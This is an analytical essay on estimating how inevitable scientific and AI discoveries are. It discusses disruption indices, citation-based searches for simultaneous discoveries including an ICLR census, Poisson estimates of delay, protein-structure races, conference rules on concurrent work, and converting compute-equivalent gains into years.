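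To build it, they used the *disruption index*, which measures whether later researchers cite a paper instead of the work it built on. It sorts later papers into three groups. Nᵢ is the number that cite the paper but none of its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both, and Nₖ the number that cite only the references:

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

If the three numbers are 80, 20 and 100, then D is 60/200, or 0.3. D can range from −1 to 1.

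Li and colleagues argue that a high D means a paper has displaced its most-cited reference, as light bulbs displaced candles. They selected 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 that had at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2. When several of these papers had displaced the same reference, the team counted those papers as one multiple discovery. The resulting distribution has a long tail, which contradicts the Poisson model, but they think it supports Merton's main claim that discoveries are inevitable.

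Their example from computer science involves Kurt Gödel, who proved in 1931 that a consistent system of arithmetic always contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. According to Li and colleagues, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing both displaced Gödel's paper. Church and Turing did make a multiple discovery in 1936, when each showed independently that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement of logic, whether it is provable. Two papers can both start from Gödel and still make different discoveries. Church's and Turing's count as the same discovery because they proved the same thing, with definitions of computation that turned out to be equivalent.

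Two papers can easily replace the same reference in later citations even though they report different discoveries. Facebook's ConvS2S and Google's Transformer both replaced attention-based recurrent translation networks, so later researchers could have cited either one instead of the Montreal paper of 2014. But ConvS2S used convolutions, and a reader could not have programmed a Transformer from that paper alone.

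Li and colleagues report that 62 percent of highly disruptive papers share a field label with their most-cited reference, compared with 1.5 percent expected by chance. They offer this as evidence that displacement happens within one research problem. But there are only 292 labels for all of science, and thousands of different discoveries carry the label "Molecular Biology", so two papers can share a label without addressing the same problem.

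The method doesn't test for independence either. Another of their examples is the double helix of DNA, which two pairs of researchers, Watson and Crick and Franklin and Gosling, described in the same issue of *Nature* in 1953. Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray results, so they might have taken longer without her. The argument that neither discoverer was necessary works only if the discoveries were independent, but Li and colleagues write above their main graph that multiple discoveries "are not independent".

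The long tail might be evidence against inevitability. The simple Poisson model gives every discovery the same m, although some problems attract hundreds of researchers and others almost nobody. If half of all possible discoveries have an m of 1.8 and the other half an m of 0.2, the average is still 1, but the share that nobody makes rises from 37 to 49 percent. A few crowded problems produce the long tail, while many others go unsolved. Li and colleagues studied only papers that succeeded, so they can't tell how many discoveries nobody made.

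### Finding papers with the same descendants

The disruption index has a more basic problem with multiples, which the University of Virginia's *A New Measure of Scientific Disruption* explains. Suppose that papers A and B report the same discovery, B cites A as a courtesy, and 100 later papers cite both but nothing older. All 100 cite A without its references, so A gets the highest possible score, 1. Because B cites A, those same papers all cite B together with one of its references, which gives B the lowest possible score, −1.

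Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, show that this happens with famous discoveries. One of their examples is the J/ψ particle, which two American teams discovered separately in 1974, and another is the work of the 1960s that predicted the Higgs boson. Their own method, which appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026, also uses citations that run through intermediate papers:

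1. A program starts at a paper and follows citations at random from one paper to the next. It does this many times for every paper.
2. It gives each paper two vectors. The *past vector* represents the earlier work that the paper draws on, and the *future vector* represents the later work that draws on the paper.
3. Training adjusts the numbers until a paper's past vector has a large dot product with the future vectors of the papers it cites, directly or through a few others.
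4. If the same later work builds on two papers, their future vectors become similar, even when one of them cites the other. The program lists such pairs as possible simultaneous discoveries.

The program measures how disruptive a paper is by comparing its past vector with its future vector. The more they differ, the more the paper changed the direction of research.

Kim and colleagues checked 80 candidate papers by hand and judged that 64 were simultaneous discoveries, a good result for a method that doesn't use the papers' content. But only 34 of the 64 were independent, and the other 30 came from the same authors. Researchers often describe one discovery in two papers, and later researchers cite both. So fewer than half of the candidates were multiples in Merton's sense, and counting all 80 would overstate the number more than twofold.

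Other ways of searching give a different proportion. Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, looked for papers that introduced the same lasting new keyword at about the same time. Of 22 such papers, 19 were independent, judging by their citations and co-authors. The sample is small, and two papers can introduce the same word without making the same discovery. Citations and author lists also can't show whether researchers talked at a conference.

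### A search of one AI conference

The closest thing to a census of multiples in deep learning is by Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*. It applies Kim and colleagues' method to 36,113 papers submitted from 2017 to 2025 to ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main conferences in the field. Huang looked for papers from the same year whose future vectors had a *cosine* of at least 0.9. (The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and its maximum is 1.)

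| Step | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Same year and similar future vectors | 483,809 |
| No author in common | 482,850 |
| At least three citations each from other ICLR papers | 334 |
| Both papers assigned to a topic | 162 |
| Both assigned to the same topic | 4 |

Huang concludes that simultaneous discoveries are about ten times rarer in AI than in physics, but most of the pairs were excluded for lack of data. Nearly all of them failed the requirement of at least three citations, because Huang counted only citations from one ICLR paper to another. The requirement was sensible because the vectors mean little with fewer citations. One of the most similar pairs in the collection, for example, matched a paper on networks with one on least-squares regression. But the requirement would also have removed any real multiple whose successors appeared mainly at other conferences. Sorting the papers into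 topics removed more pairs, since a third of all the papers fitted none of the 113 topics.

Huang then checked the 80 most similar of the 162 pairs. A pair passed if neither paper cited the other and at least a fifth of the papers that cited the less-cited one also cited its partner. The test is weak because a paper with three citations needs to share only one of them with its partner. Of the 80 pairs, 61 passed, but only one of the 80 was on a single topic, so at least 60 of the 61 consisted of papers on different topics.

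The pair on a single topic is two robotics papers from 2023. Huang describes it as the first simultaneous discovery at ICLR that the procedure confirmed. Judging by their titles, though, the papers share a subject and some readers but don't seem to report the same discovery. One appears to be about learning which measurements determine whether an object fits, and the other appears to offer a standard test for robot hands.

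The comparison with physics is also doubtful, because the figures don't measure how often physicists or AI researchers make the same discovery. Kim and colleagues found that 64 of their 80 candidate multiples held up. Huang's nearest equivalent is almost the same, 61 out of 80, although an automatic test is a poor substitute for reading the papers.

Huang thinks preprints may be one reason multiples are rarer in AI, if they really are. A team that would once have learned of a rival's work only after publishing its own now sees it online months earlier and cites it, so parallel discoveries become a series of papers that cite earlier ones. Huang also suggests that research topics at ICLR change so quickly that one of two similar papers soon becomes the standard reference, and that many papers look alike only because they use the same benchmark.

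Huang's figures offer little support for the explanation from preprints, though it is plausible. If rivals routinely cited each other's preprints, many of the most similar pairs should contain such a citation, but only 7 of the top 80 do. Preprints could also have led some teams to abandon their work, as Merton would have expected, leaving no papers to count. But that doesn't clearly explain why AI would differ from physics, where researchers were already sharing preprints online in the early 1990s.

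The three flow papers of autumn 2022 are a useful test of Huang's search because all three went to ICLR, so the search could have found them. Huang never mentions them, though one pair of them could be among the three same-topic pairs that Huang doesn't name. The flow matching paper could not have passed the final check with either of the others, because its published version cites both as concurrent work. Most of the other papers behind deep learning's breakthroughs, including those on AlexNet, ResNet and the Transformer, appeared at other conferences and were not in the data.

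Rejecting every pair in which one paper cites the other would exclude papers that acknowledge a rival's work without having learned from it. Accepting all such pairs would include papers that did build on each other. Telling the two apart requires checking the dates, which suggest that the flow papers were independent work.

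## Estimating delay from near-concurrent papers

The dates of the flow papers bear on delay as well as independence. A short calculation turns such dates into an expected wait:

1. Define the result narrowly, so that a reader could program the same method from any paper that counts.
2. Choose a period starting with the first paper, and collect every dated paper from that period that contains the result.
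3. Keep only the papers whose authors began before they could have known of the first one.
4. Divide the number of papers left, n, by the length of the period, T. This is the *arrival rate*, the expected number of independent discoveries per unit of time.
5. Invert the rate. The expected wait for the next discovery is T/n.

For attention, *Memory Networks* and *Neural Turing Machines* both followed the Montreal paper within about seven weeks. Two papers in seven weeks give a mean wait of about 3.5 weeks.

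Two papers are very little evidence, however. Suppose discoveries arrive at random at a constant rate, as in the Poisson model. If the true mean wait were 29 weeks, two or more papers would still appear within seven weeks about 2.5 percent of the time. If it were one week, two or fewer would appear in that time about as rarely. The 95 percent interval for the mean wait therefore runs from about 1 to 29 weeks.

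Even a count of two is generous. *Memory Networks* lacked the averaging, so it fails the first step, and *Neural Turing Machines* may not have been independent.

| Papers that count | Mean wait | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 weeks | 1 to 29 weeks |
| 1 | 7 weeks | 1.3 weeks to 5.3 years |
| 0 | no estimate | 2 weeks or more |

Dropping one paper only doubles the mean, but it raises the upper limit from about seven months to more than five years. If neither paper counts, there is no upper limit.

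If DeepMind's work was certainly independent, then without the Montreal paper DeepMind would still have published the operation, about seven weeks later. This estimate doesn't require the arrival rate. The rate is useful for judging whether such a short gap was luck, and for guessing how long the wait would have been without either team. It applies only to the idea, not to its demonstration in translation.

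### Races to publish a protein

Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and similar molecules, keep much better records of parallel work. Nearly all journals require them to deposit a structure in the Protein Data Bank before publication. The bank records the date of deposit and hides the structure until its release, usually two to six months later. A team that deposits its structure before a rival's is released can't have learned the answer from the rival's structure.

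*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used these dates to find 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of all projects. The bank releases a structure after a year even if nobody publishes it, so the data include teams that deposited their work and then gave up on publishing.

In one race, teams at Leiden University and the University of California, Irvine, studied how the same two proteins fit together. Leiden collected its X-ray data in February 2012, seven months before Irvine. But Irvine deposited its structure on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden. Irvine's structure came out on 19 June and Leiden's on 21 August, so without the Irvine team the structure would have come out about nine weeks later. In the races with complete dates, the loser's release came an average of 0.36 years, or a little over four months, after the winner's.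 The true average is slightly shorter, because Hill and Stein left out races that ended less than two weeks apart.

Losing at this late stage did only moderate harm. It lowered the chance of publication by 2.6 percentage points, from 88 percent, and cut citations over five years by 21 percent. The 822 structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed expected to lose 59 percent of citations. They also put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27 percent, when it was about 3 percent. Researchers this pessimistic may well abandon projects they could still publish.

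Teams that lost the race after collecting data but before depositing a structure had time to change their plans. They took 1.4 years longer to get from data to release than teams that lost after depositing. They put more structures into each paper, and their titles mentioned "structure" less often and words such as "function" and "mechanism" more often. They were also more likely to use a technique that starts from a similar known structure, which the winner had just supplied. Someone searching for duplicate results would miss some of these papers and date the others too late. Teams that gave up before depositing anything left no record in this data either.

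Bikard (2020), in *Idea twins*, instead used citations to identify simultaneous discoveries. When two teams make the same discovery, later authors often cite their papers side by side. Bikard's program searched for such pairs and found 10,927. For each pair, the data include the similarity of the texts, the number of months between the papers and whether a journal printed them back to back (INSEAD Knowledge, *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*). Bikard mainly wanted to compare what becomes of the same idea in different settings, since both papers in a pair draw on an idea with almost the same potential.

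The gaps between twin papers probably underestimate delay. A paper gets into the collection only if later authors give it a share of the credit, and the longer it comes out after the first paper, the smaller that share is. In the races Hill and Stein studied, losing papers that came out within a month of the winner received about as many citations as the winner, while those eight months behind received about half as many.

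### Which way the errors go

People usually notice duplicate papers first and estimate the delay afterward, which makes delays look too short. If 1,000 discoveries each had a true expected wait of two years, about 65 of them would, by luck, have a second finder within seven weeks. Anyone who studied only those 65 would estimate a wait of seven weeks or less, at most about a fifteenth of the true figure. Choosing discoveries for their importance, and counting the ones without duplicates too, avoids this bias. If ten discoveries, watched for seven weeks each, produce three further papers, the estimated mean wait is 70/3, or about 23 weeks.

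The seven-week period for attention has a similar flaw, because it ends with the last paper counted. Extending it to the end of 2014 without finding more independent papers would raise the mean wait from 3.5 to almost nine weeks. But by December most researchers who might have discovered attention could have read about it, so the lack of further independent discoveries would be weak evidence of a longer wait.

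Delays can also look too long, because would-be discoverers hear the news and stop or turn to something else, as the early losers in structural biology did. Patents give a rough idea of the size of this effect. Clancy describes a study by Lück and colleagues, which found that the number of later applications overlapping with pending ones fell by 5 to 15 percent after the American patent office began to publish applications at 18 months instead of waiting until it granted them. The effect may be larger in deep learning, where preprints are free and researchers read them within days.

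Excluding papers that cite the first one, as Huang did, can also make delays look too long. In Hill and Stein's races, a third of the losing papers cite the winning paper, although every losing team had deposited its structure before it could see the winner's. The share is 64 percent among losing papers that came out more than eight months later.

A shared source distorts the estimate mainly when we are estimating the delay without that source. For example, the Montreal and DeepMind teams may both have built on Graves's soft window, so the dates of their papers are a poor guide to how long the delay would have been without it. If one team learned from the other, the count of independent discoveries is too high and the estimated delay too short.

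The rate can also change. As chips and software get cheaper, more people can try an idea, so a rate measured at the time of the first discovery will usually overstate the wait. For example, at a constant rate of one discovery every ten years, there is an even chance of a discovery within about seven years. If the rate starts there but doubles every year, that time falls to about two and a half years. Clancy points out that the rate can also fall if a field moves on and nobody returns to the problem.

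Clancy estimated how often science would miss an idea altogether by assuming a constant chance each year that somebody else publishes it. If that chance is 2 to 3 percent, the chance that nobody does within 20 years is 54 to 67 percent. At 10 percent a year, which may be closer to the truth for important ideas, it is 12 percent.

The result depends heavily on what period the 2 to 3 percent covers. Clancy assumes that a project takes a year, but Hill and Stein's races cover only the few months between deposit and release. About 2.5 percent of their projects lost a race in that time. If that period averaged four months, the yearly chance of losing a race is about 7 percent, and the chance of a 20-year gap falls to 22 percent.

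An average rate can also make the average wait look too short, because rates probably differ a great deal between problems, as the long-tailed counts of Li and colleagues suggest. If half of all problems attract 1.8 discoveries a year and the other half 0.2, the average rate is one a year, which implies a wait of one year. But the waits are about seven months for the first half and five years for the second, an average of 2.8 years.

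### Records that would help in machine learning

The archive of ICLR, the conference that Huang searched, is the closest thing machine learning has to the Protein Data Bank's record of losers. The deadline for ICLR 2027 is 16 September 2026, and decisions are due on 9 December. After that, all submissions become public under their authors' names, including rejected ones and those withdrawn after the deadline. In a post on its new policies, ICLR also encourages outsiders to analyze the review data. At NeurIPS, another leading conference, rejected papers stay private unless their authors choose to release them.

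If two teams submit the same result by the same deadline and neither has posted a preprint, each must have finished before it could read the other's paper. The archive would also show when a rejected paper was first submitted. That date may establish that the work was independent, even though papers published elsewhere a year later are often mistaken for imitations.

Submissions are still a weaker record than protein deposits. Researchers can compare two proteins in the Protein Data Bank by their chemical sequences, but someone has to read two machine learning papers to judge whether they report the same result. Teams that give up before the deadline don't appear in the record. Comparisons between years are also getting harder, because AI tools let people write many more papers and ICLR has begun to limit submissions in response. A rise in duplicates might reflect more papers per researcher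 rather than shorter delays.

Code histories could fill some of the gaps. Most programmers use software that saves each change with its date, so the history can show when a team first tried a method, much as the date of X-ray collection does for a protein. If DeepMind's code from August 2014 contained a softmax over the rows of memory, that would settle that its version of attention was independent of Montreal's. ICLR encourages authors to submit code but doesn't require it, and a copy of the finished program lacks the history. Programmers can also alter the saved dates, so the most reliable histories are those uploaded to an outside service at the time.

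Conference rules on contemporaneous work are easier to apply. They define how recent a rival's paper must be for reviewers not to hold it against a submission. NeurIPS (2026), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML, in *Peer-review Ethics*), ICLR (for its 2026 conference) and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) all publish such rules.

| Organizer | What counts as contemporaneous | What authors should still do |
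|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | papers online after 1 March 2026, including preprints | cite and discuss them, and compare results where feasible |
| ICML | work made public less than two months before the deadline | nothing, though discussion is welcome |
| ICLR | papers published after peer review in the last two months; authors need not compare their work with preprints of any age | cite related work they know of |
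| ACL | papers that appeared less than three months before the deadline, reviewed or not | cite and discuss them where feasible |

These rules protect authors from unfair rejection, but they are poor tests of independence. A team can read a preprint and copy a formula from it in an afternoon. ICML tells reviewers to presume that recent work by other authors is independent. ICLR excuses authors from comparing their work even with an old, widely read preprint. The NeurIPS rule is the most useful here because it counts any paper that influenced a submission as prior work, whatever its date, though the conference mostly has to trust authors to admit the influence.

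A window of two or three months is still a reasonable first filter. It would admit *Neural Turing Machines*, which would then need closer checking. It would exclude ResNet, which called the first highway paper concurrent although that paper had come out seven months earlier.

### Turning a gain into years

When an idea has only one known finder, there are no gaps between papers to measure. An alternative is to work out how long the field would have needed to make up for the missing idea with other improvements. *Effective compute* is the computing power used in training, multiplied by the gains from better methods. If it grows g-fold a year, then after t years it has grown gᵗ-fold. An innovation with a compute-equivalent gain of G is therefore worth the time it takes for gᵗ to reach G:

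t = ln G / ln g

With a gain of 10 and fourfold growth a year, t is 2.303/1.386, or about 1.7 years.

The estimated delay depends as much on the choice of g as on the size of the gain. Ho and colleagues' 7.2-fold gain for the Transformer equals nearly two years of progress in training methods alone, but only 1.4 years of growth in training budgets. If budgets and methods both keep improving, the same gain equals less than one year of their combined progress.

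The measured growth may also include the innovation itself. Suppose effective compute grew fourfold a year for five years, or 1,024-fold in total, and one innovation contributed a factor of ten. Without it, growth would have been about 102-fold, or 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, making up the missing factor of ten would take 2.5 years instead of 1.7.

The formula fails when more computing power can't replace the innovation. Microsoft's plain 34-layer network did worse than a shallower one even after three times as many training steps, so no finite G describes the benefit of adding shortcuts. The formula also fails if G changes with scale. In the speech experiments that compared LSTMs with Transformers, the gain grew roughly as the 0.15 power of compute. A tenfold gain that grew this way would take about two years (1.7/0.85) to make up. The delay could be far longer if disappointing results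 discourage investors, because g may then fall.

Even when the formula works, it assumes that nobody ever finds the missing idea. If somebody might find it, the field catches up either when they do or when growth has made up for its absence, whichever comes first. If the chance of finding the idea is constant over time and the mean wait is one year, the average delay in the example drops from 1.7 years to about 0.8.

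### When delays add up

Five successive ideas that each came a year late may or may not set the field back by five years, depending on what was holding it back. In the simplest case, a breakthrough needs both a set of ideas and fast enough hardware, and comes as soon as both are ready. The table gives an invented example in which the ideas are ready in 2005 and the hardware in 2012.

| Total delay to the ideas | Ideas ready | Hardware ready | Breakthrough |
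|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2005 | 2012 | 2012 |
| 6 years | 2011 | 2012 | 2012 |
| 8 years | 2013 | 2012 | 2013 |

Three ideas that each come two years late cause no overall delay here, because the field would have spent those years waiting for chips anyway. A fourth two-year delay adds one year. Backpropagation and convolutional networks could likewise have come much later without delaying AlexNet. But by 2012, suitable graphics cards had been on sale for two or three years, so any further delay in trying them on ImageNet would have added its full length to the overall delay.

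A delay to one idea can also delay later work by less than its full length if that work needs a newer idea too. The Transformer used shortcuts, from December 2015, and layer normalization, from July 2016, and appeared 11 months after layer normalization. If shortcuts had come a year late, in December 2016, the last component would have arrived five months later than it did. Assuming the team still needed 11 months, the Transformer would have slipped by five months. The slip would have been the same if layer normalization had also been five months late.

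Delays add up when each idea grows out of work on the one before and the hardware is already good enough. If shortcuts had been a year late and the Google team had also been missing, another group would have started its search five months late and taken perhaps one to two years longer than Google did. Losses also add up if two innovations never arrive and their gains are separate. Losing a tenfold gain and a fourfold gain leaves a 40-fold gap, which takes 2.7 years to close at fourfold growth a year, with 1.7 years for the first and one for the second. If both innovations fix the same weakness, the combined loss is smaller.

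Good early results attract money for more chips, so a late idea can delay the hardware too. When that happens, the date in the hardware column moves later and the slack disappears.
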